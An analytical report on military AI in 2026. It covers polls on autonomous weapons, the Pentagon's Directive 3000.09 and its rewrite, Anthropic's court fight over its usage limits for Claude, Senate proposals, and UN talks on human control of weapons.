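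In February 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Morning Consult polled 1,976 Americans for ITIF, a technology think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It also reports that 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49 per cent wanted to research but not deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even research.

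Among Republicans, 81 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision and 35 per cent wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons. These figures add up to 116 per cent, so at least 16 per cent of Republicans must have given both answers. They may have imagined an AI-controlled weapon that still needs human approval, in which case they were not supporting an autonomous weapon.

In a March poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), 53 per cent of respondents said military policy should "definitely" require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target. Another 20 per cent said "probably", and 12 per cent said no. The poll shows that most Americans want a person to approve each attack, but not how much checking they expect from that person. The officer called B., for example, approved lethal force after spending about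 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

The age gap among Americans has reversed. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, 41 per cent of those under 35 supported using autonomous weapons, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. In the later Gallup poll, older Americans were more supportive. Gallup also found that adults under 40 were more likely to think AI will worsen national security risks. Young people may have liked the idea of autonomous weapons more before AI became part of their daily lives, though the two polls used different questions.

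### Six uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers six uses of military AI, because a single question about killer robots can't show what people think of the software that armies use most. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Nearly all of them must have answered before the strike on the school in Minab.

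Three of the uses did not directly involve killing. The AI analysed satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommended safe evacuation routes, or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications. In the other three, it identified possible targets for future air strikes, suggested ways to attack during a battle, or ran a defence system that detected and destroyed enemy units without human intervention. Within each set, the AI did more of the work in each successive use. People rated each use from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate".

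The fully autonomous lethal system scored lowest in every country. The table shows its average score and that of the software that identifies targets for air strikes. It also shows how strongly people agreed, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

| Country | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI destroys enemy units on its own | Machines should never decide |
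|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, average acceptance of the autonomous system was above the midpoint in eight countries and just below it in Britain. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, which would put every country on the accepting side, but they also describe Britain as below the midpoint, which is only true if the midpoint is 4. The British score is based on 767 answers, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.75 to 4.03, and the German one from 4.01 to 4.29. The British public is thus close to neutral on average and the German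 public only slightly in favour. The other five uses all scored at least 4.45 in every country.

The British answers on the autonomous system were spread almost as widely as if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points on the scale, so an average near the middle does not mean that people agreed.

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Spaniards agreed very strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet on average they found it fairly appropriate for an AI to destroy enemy units "without human intervention". The wording probably explains part of this. The question about appropriateness described a defence system and "enemy units", which may have made people think of incoming missiles or tanks, while the statement was about life and death. People also find it easy to agree with a principle that doesn't mention an enemy. They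 would probably have rated a drone that hunts individual soldiers as less appropriate.

The scores for air-strike targets come closest to measuring public opinion of systems such as the Gospel and Maven, and all nine publics leaned towards approval. But respondents were told only that AI would "identify potential targets", not that an officer might then spend just 20 seconds checking a target or that the records behind it might be ten years old.

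The results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier polls. In 2018, 65 per cent of Spanish respondents and 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 54 per cent in Britain. In 2026, respondents in Spain and China were far more accepting than those in Britain. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may have changed people's minds, but the questions were too different to tell how much opinion changed.

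### People differ more than countries do

Differences between countries, such as the higher average score in China than in Britain, account for about 5 per cent of the variance in people's overall support for military AI. The rest comes from disagreement among people in the same country, so nationality is a weak predictor of a person's views. When each person's scores for the six uses are averaged, two people from the same country typically differ by about 1.4 points, while the averages of two countries typically differ by about 0.3.

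That figure covers all six uses together, but countries also differed little on autonomous killing in particular. The published averages and spreads imply that about 5 per cent of the variance on that question also lies between countries.

Jungherr and colleagues advise caution in comparing the country averages, because people in different countries may use the same scale differently. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no answers, so the published averages may slightly overstate public acceptance.

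Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support for military AI better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. They asked whether AI would bring economic growth and help governments plan, parties communicate with voters, and humanity deal with threats to its existence. With other attitudes held equal, people who scored one point higher on these questions rated military AI 0.45 points higher, while one more point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, was associated with only 0.17 points more support. Moral objections to lethal autonomy were barely related to support for the six uses as a whole, but moderately related to rejection of the autonomous lethal system.

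These attitudes account for about half of the small differences between countries. People in China and Taiwan believed most in AI's benefits and were also the most accepting of its military use. Because Taiwan is a democracy, its high score suggests that support in China does not come only from fear of contradicting the government, though that fear could still have affected some answers. Hawkishness explains much less about Britain. The British were the most hawkish of the six European publics surveyed but the least willing to let AI kill on its own, while the Italians, the least hawkish, were among the more willing.

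People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want their own country to be without it. That would fit the Gallup result on rivals. In the same poll, 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would attack the United States with AI within 20 years. Another explanation is that some people regard AI as powerful, for good and ill. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right, or whether people who changed their minds about AI would also change their minds about AI weapons.

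### Films, fears and the peace constitution

People in countries with similar scores can have quite different things in mind. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They asked which stories about AI in war people knew and what those stories left out.

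In all four countries, people said the story that had influenced them most was that AI makes weapons smarter and armies stronger. The story of machines rising up against humans came second everywhere except Japan. A third of Japanese respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent of Indian respondents.

The written answers differed more between countries. Many French respondents worried that people would lose control of AI or become dependent on it. Americans often feared that the wrong people would use it. More than a quarter of the Indians who gave a substantive answer named local works, mostly films such as *Robot*, and some Indians were pleased that AI could help their army protect people. Several Japanese respondents rejected the premise ("There should be no war") or pointed to their country's pacifist constitution. The Japanese were also the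 most uncertain, as they had been in the 2018 Ipsos poll.

Bode and colleagues found that respondents leaned towards a negative view of these technologies and mostly supported regulation. Just over half of the Americans said that popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulation. Carpenter, by contrast, had found in a survey that reminding Americans of *The Terminator* made no significant difference to their views. Both results could be true, since a brief reminder adds little to a lifetime of watching films, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Bode and colleagues interpreted the answers instead of analysing them statistically, so their work is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each reason is.

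### Moral conviction or error rates

In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of people who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 45 per cent were concerned about technical failures. Respondents could choose several reasons, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents would change their minds if the weapons became reliable.

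In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) tested this on 999 Americans in June 2022. In their scenario, a UN-backed force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria suspects that a village contains a training camp. The commander can send a drone whose pilot chooses the targets or one whose software chooses them. Both drones kill people, so the choice separates feelings about autonomy from feelings about weapons, as Horowitz had wanted.

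The researchers gave different groups different information about how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. Only the first percentage in this table was published, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | about 60% |
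| Much higher with the human pilot | about 65% |

Roughly half of Americans seem to prefer the human pilot only if the pilot makes no more mistakes than the machine. Many of them assume this is the case. In a separate survey, 300 people who read the scenario without any figures estimated the risk of misidentification at an average of 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one.

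About a third still chose the human pilot when he was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them presumably think that only people should decide to kill people, and one participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others may not have believed the numbers. The share choosing the human pilot was barely lower with the large gap in the table's last row than with the smaller gap, which suggests that more accuracy would not win over most of this group.

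The two other main objections to killer robots had less effect. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone, although in another survey 57 per cent thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for such a drone. In the same survey, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity. Few of these Americans seem to have thought about the matter in those terms, although Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to build their case on dignity. More of them, 41 per cent, said being killed by a computer program was less ethical. *Algorithmic Aversion?* recommends that campaigners combine moral arguments with arguments about accidents.

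The scenario may have encouraged people to approve of the autonomous drone because the enemy was a terrorist group. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested this with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, where two of the researchers work. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people in similar ways in all four countries. Support was higher in China than in the other three. The nine-country survey, which did not include Brazil, also found more support in China than in the United States or Germany.

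Moral conviction and concern about mistakes can also go together. A woman may be morally convinced that armies must spare civilians, and therefore favour an autonomous drone once she learns that it kills fewer of them. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) therefore distinguish whether people hold a view as a moral conviction from whether they care about what the weapon is or what it does. An earlier draft, *Morally Opposed?* (2020), described people who judge by moral instinct and people who judge by moral outcomes as different types. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common but that some opposition depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

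The evidence so far suggests that more of the public's opposition depends on error rates than campaigners' polls indicate, though a sizeable minority would object to any autonomous weapon. But respondents in these experiments were told the error rate as a fact. In a real war, the figure would come from an army or a manufacturer, and critics would dispute it, as they dispute the claim that Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time. Opposition could therefore last much longer than the experiments imply, even if the machines improve.

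Findings also differ somewhat on how much people distrust the machines. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, in which the degree of autonomy had little effect on trust in a system's reliability. Respondents to the Nigerian scenario had rated the autonomous drone as much less reliable than a piloted one, perhaps because they compared the two directly.

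Zwald and colleagues found that people blamed the drone operator less for civilian deaths as the machine became more autonomous. They also felt less of the kind of trust they would place in another person. The reduced blame is roughly the responsibility gap that Sparrow described, as the public sees it, and it gives operators a reason to welcome autonomy.

### People nobody has asked

Jungherr and colleagues list Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries missing from their survey. Ipsos surveyed all of these except Ukraine in 2018, when Israelis were evenly divided and Russians were mostly opposed. Those two results are not a safe guide to opinion today because they predate the war in Gaza and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

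There seems to be no comparable poll from Ukraine, Iran or Gaza, where people have lived with AI-assisted attacks. The 2018 poll also left out Libya, where drones reportedly hunted fighters without an operator in 2020. South Africa was the only African country included. Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* describes an early online survey with responses from 54 countries, but the sample was not representative and had only a little over 1,000 people, or about 19 per country on average.

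People near the fighting might fear a faulty machine more than a respondent in Madrid would, or they might be more eager for any weapon that stops the other side. The Americans in the drone experiment could choose the machine that made fewer mistakes at no risk to themselves. The civilians the drone might mistake for insurgents lived in a Nigerian village, and neither the 2018 poll nor the 2026 survey included Nigeria.

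## The American dispute over who must decide

Nearly four in five Americans say a human should make the final decision before any use of lethal force, but Pentagon policy has never required it. Since 2012 the policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what is appropriate. In 2026 the president ordered a rewrite of the policy, and senators tried to put their own version into law. The AI company Anthropic went to court that year after the Pentagon blacklisted it for insisting on its own limits.

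### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to reduce failures that could lead weapons to attack unintended targets.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. If a weapon cannot attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who orders or operates an attack must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

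None of this requires a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It adds that, contrary to several news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The captain who sends a drone to attack vans at a brickworks after dark could therefore comply with the directive without ever hearing of Anton, if she chose the place, the hours and the type of target with care.

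The US government defended the vague wording in a 2018 paper. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew with a missile seconds away can't deliberate like officers planning to bomb a building. But if the standard changes with every case, outsiders would struggle to tell when someone has broken it. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association complained that the 2023 revision left the phrase as unclear as before.

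The directive is more specific about who must approve a new weapon. Three senior officials must agree before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, and three must agree again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent, and some weapons are exempt.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is the senior review required? |
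|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |
| Missile that attacks only a target a person has selected | Yes | No |
| Software that recommends targets to a person | No | No |

The exemption for automatic defences covers only systems that target objects, such as missiles or drones. A system that defended a base by shooting at people would need the review.

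### Why recommendations fall outside it

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover software that recommends targets. It would apply to the missiles that hit the school in Minab, but not to the database that listed the school as part of a naval base.

The missiles would presumably count as semi-autonomous, meaning they engage only targets a human operator has selected. The definition doesn't depend on how the operator selects a target, so an officer who accepts a name from a ranked list after 20 seconds has selected a target just as much as one who has studied the man for a week.

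The software is still subject to the law of war, which covers every strike, and to the department's 2020 ethical principles, which cover all its AI. The principles require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to understand the technology to an appropriate degree, so they depend on the same undefined word, "appropriate". They also don't require three senior officials to approve a program before anyone uses it to choose targets.

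According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an operator could comply with the directive by authorizing a recommendation she had only scanned. The military could even automate the next step without requiring anyone to approve it. The advocacy group doesn't want a ban on autonomy, which it thinks has many benefits the United States can't give up.

Some people who want the military to adopt autonomy much faster also object to the gap. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the decision to kill increasingly happens in the software that directs drones, so the Pentagon should treat that software as a weapon. They leave unclear how much software this would cover. Their formal definition covers only systems that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which excludes Maven as long as a person has to approve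 its suggestions. But they also write that the directive should cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that only merges old intelligence records.

### The rewrite and the push for speed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models, an early step in what became known as the "AI-first" policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

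President Trump went further on 5 June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Congress should know, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report any change to the directive, with reasons, to the defence committees within 30 days.

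The memorandum requires AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. It also keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations listed in that paragraph concern free speech, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, not attacks on the wrong target. Commanders must already answer for unlawful attacks under the law of war, so the omission doesn't change their duties.

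Supporters of the memorandum point to its emphasis on testing and on the chain of command. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says it only pays lip service to constitutional rights. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about soldiers, and asked in a letter (Gallego, 2026) how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by targeting recommendations. He questioned whether anyone could analyse the risks properly in 90 days. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

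The Pentagon's budget suggests it wants to move quickly. Bondar and Mande report that its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would meanwhile cut funding for its office of operational testing by two thirds.

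### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These details come from a federal court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

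On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 28th, the United States went to war with Iran and used Maven, which relied partly on Claude.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

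The Pentagon argues that soldiers and elected leaders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company shouldn't be able to overrule them. If the military depends on a model, a supplier could endanger troops by withdrawing or altering it. The June memorandum says that no company may be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that a chief executive should have no more power over software this important than over the nuclear arsenal.

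A contract that bans "autonomous" warfare could also be hard to apply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. An officer defending a base against a swarm of drones might not know whether the supplier's lawyers would count her defences as autonomous weapons.

Anthropic can reply that a seller is entitled to refuse work its product isn't fit for. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that language models are brittle and can be confident and wrong. The promise to use Claude only lawfully would also have given the company little assurance about weapons, because American policy already permits autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and the June memorandum itself calls for models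 from several companies.

The government did more than move its business to other companies, and an appeals court later ruled for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes Anthropic's petition for a rehearing. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

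The timing of the ban gives both sides an argument. The military was using Claude in a war when Hegseth made his determination, which is odd if Claude was a serious risk. But the Pentagon can answer that this dependence was the reason to worry about a supplier that set conditions on the use of its product.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one of them was "illegal and baseless" and unlawful retaliation against the company, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

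On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Two of the three judges held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. At that point, Anthropic had defeated one designation and was still subject to the other.

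Neither ruling was about how much a person has to decide before a strike. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, it could still have used Claude to help find targets for people to approve. The officers who handled the Minab target would have had the same outdated entry and been under the same pressure to start the war with a long list of targets.

The dispute has nevertheless affected other suppliers. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If that reading is right, a company that doubts its model is ready for use in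 a weapon has a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

### What Congress has tried

Critics of the Pentagon want the rules in a statute because directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised", as one critic writes in Small Wars Journal (2026). Congress has made it harder to do this quietly. Besides the rule about changes to the directive, the Congressional Research Service lists an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due until 2029, and a duty to notify Congress of waivers. These laws require the Pentagon to inform Congress of what it is doing, but they don't set a minimum level of human judgment.

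The most detailed attempt to do so came in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

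Such records could have helped investigators trace the naval-base label back to its source after Minab. They would help a reviewer before a strike only if her screen showed them and she had time to read them. The provisions Liang describes set no minimum review time and no limit on the number of targets per officer.

Collecting reports of near misses would address another weakness. If a reviewer catches an error and deletes the target, other units may never learn of it. They may also never learn of failures in weapons tests. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* mentions a recent Navy trial in which a drone caused a tugboat to capsize.

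Alongside its restrictions, the Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and calls for a robotics and autonomous systems command. Another provision, by the Democrat Mark Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon fewer instructions and more discretion. Liang was uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage.

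The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held its hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), three months later, on 16 September. The notice explicitly mentioned decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting, and raised the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions. House members James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, hosted the hearing. The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir.

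Oliverio reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough. That warning also applies to the Senate draft, much of which concerns a person's ability to step in, because an officer can have a working stop button but no reason to press it. The commission can hold hearings but doesn't write legislation, and this hearing does not appear to have led to a bill.

### The facts each side relies on

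Officials argue first that rivals won't wait. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told senators in April, naming targeting cycles among the things AI improves (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Soldiers describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster has an advantage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts this as a serious case for autonomy, although ARI wants tighter rules.

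The argument also has a humane version. When Iran shot down an American fighter jet in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande cite the rescue as a reason to send machines instead of people. In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

The claim about rivals is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very precise. Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Earlier in the same analysis, they write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, though Russia has come closest. Even if Russia had one, the need for speed would depend on the target. There is no time for a second opinion when a drone is about to hit a trench, but there is when the target is a building that has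 been on a list since 2013.

Officials also argue that commanders stay responsible and people keep the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired general David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, another retired general, favours using AI to select targets because it can go through far more data than people can. The argument assumes that commanders can still judge an AI recommendation, which critics dispute.

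It also assumes that someone can find out afterwards what went wrong. When critics asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. A commander can still answer for such a strike, but without knowing whether she followed the software, nobody can judge whether she relied on it too much or fix it if it was wrong.

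The critics' argument is partly about what a decision is. They say an officer who can't tell whether a file is wrong, and has no time to find out, has not decided anything about the person in it, however carefully she reads it. This argument does not depend on soldiers deferring to machines.

The critics have less evidence of how often this happens among American forces than among Israel's. B.'s figure of 20 seconds comes from Gaza. The number of strikes in Iran suggests that reviews were short, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. The experiments on soldiers give only limited support to the idea that they follow AI blindly. Opinio Juris adds that the usual tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure and in a military hierarchy, so a high score doesn't prove the officials right.

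The Pentagon could narrow the disagreement by publishing how long its officers spend on each recommended target, how many they reject and how many they approve that later prove wrong. If officers spent only a few seconds on each target and rejected almost none, that would support the critics, unless the recommendations were almost always right. Long reviews that catch most of the errors would support the generals. The records the Senate draft requires would supply some of these figures, though Congress might have to read them in secret.

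## How other governments and the United Nations treat human control

American policy allows weapons that choose their own targets, as long as people exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force. Other governments are often just as vague. In September 2026, none of the 11 governments compared here asked for a rule that a person must approve each attack. They disagreed about what people must be able to do before and during an attack, and about whether any rules should be binding.

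Their talks take place under the CCW, the UN weapons convention, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Most of the table's statements on the human role come from the expert group's last session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The statements on a treaty come mainly from a meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

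| Government | Human role in an attack | New binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| China | Human control is essential but need not be constant | Open to any next step that all states accept |
| Russia | Human control matters, but each state should choose its form | No |
| United Kingdom | People must judge the expected effects and apply suitable controls | Did not ask for one |
| France | The law does not always demand direct control of the weapon | Would accept negotiations or a weaker compromise |
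| Germany | Had concerns about requiring control throughout an attack | Wants a "meaningful instrument", legal form not stated |
| Israel | No person needs to determine that each use is lawful | Existing law is enough |
| India | Various ways of aborting an attack can count | Wants more discussion first |
| Japan | People judge case by case what the law requires | Wants rules that all states can accept |
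| Ukraine | People must judge the expected effects against the law | Not addressed in its statement |
| Brazil | Control and human judgment are central | Yes |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control | Yes, as soon as possible |

The entries on the human role for France, Germany and India rest on other delegations' accounts of what they had said.

Sri Lanka came closer than any of the other governments to demanding that a person be involved in every attack. It called "indirect" control a legal loophole that would let machines attack without anyone supervising them at the time, though it accepted that real operations need some flexibility. Singapore objected that a person defending against missiles seconds away can't think fast enough to step in usefully.

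None of the 11 governments has brought decision-support systems into these talks. Lavender and Maven can't attack anything themselves, so they fall outside the expert group's definition, however little time an officer spends reviewing their suggestions.

On 4 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A Patriot battery with an automatic firing mode might therefore count even while its crew fires by hand. If an army connected targeting software to drones that could launch without a person, the combination would presumably count too. The software used before the Minab strike still would not count, because people launched the missiles.

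### How to ban almost nothing

In April 2018 China told the expert group it wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed the support of a major military power, but China's position paper that year listed five features of such weapons. They carry enough of a charge to kill, operate without human intervention or control in any part of the task, cannot be stopped once they have started, and kill regardless of the conditions and the target. They also learn from their surroundings and can develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

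This ban would not cover the drone that attacks vans at the brickworks if the captain had a button to stop it. It would not cover the Harpy either, because the Harpy attacks only radars. A weapon with all five features would already be illegal, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few generals would want a weapon they couldn't switch off. China could therefore support the ban without giving up any drone it was likely to build. The proposal also left states free to develop and produce the weapons it covered.

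Britain has also used a narrow definition. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition differed from those of other governments. Nobody could build such a system in 2017, so Britain gave up little by saying that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Such a system looks more feasible now that language models can interpret loosely worded orders. France rejects "fully" autonomous weapons but accepts "partially" autonomous ones, so its position depends on how "fully" is defined.

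In September 2026 all of these governments joined a consensus on a much broader definition. China's acceptance is a real change from 2018, but a definition doesn't ban anything, and the separate prohibitions can still be narrow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would have banned autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't be used lawfully. Such weapons are illegal whether or not they are autonomous.

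A stronger prohibition in the draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) wanted to keep it because, combined with requirements that weapons be predictable and explainable, it would put the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice. An army that couldn't say what its drone would do over a town would not have been allowed to use it there. Brazil said afterwards that the final report fails to recognise this prohibition, so the group ended up with a wider definition and weaker bans.

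The report dropped another clause from the December draft, which said that states "shall" refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. On 3 September, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he deleted the paragraph.

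### The phrase about human control

Several governments had asked for meaningful human control. Belgium reminded the group in September that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means the amount of human involvement can vary with the situation. For example, a ship's crew might let a weapon fire at incoming missiles over an empty sea, while the same navy might need far more control over a drone above a market.

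The phrase leaves open when a person has to be involved. In 2025, Robert in den Bosch asked governments whether people must directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and attacks a target, or whether they can exercise control beforehand (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists his questions). By September 2026, his draft said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly".

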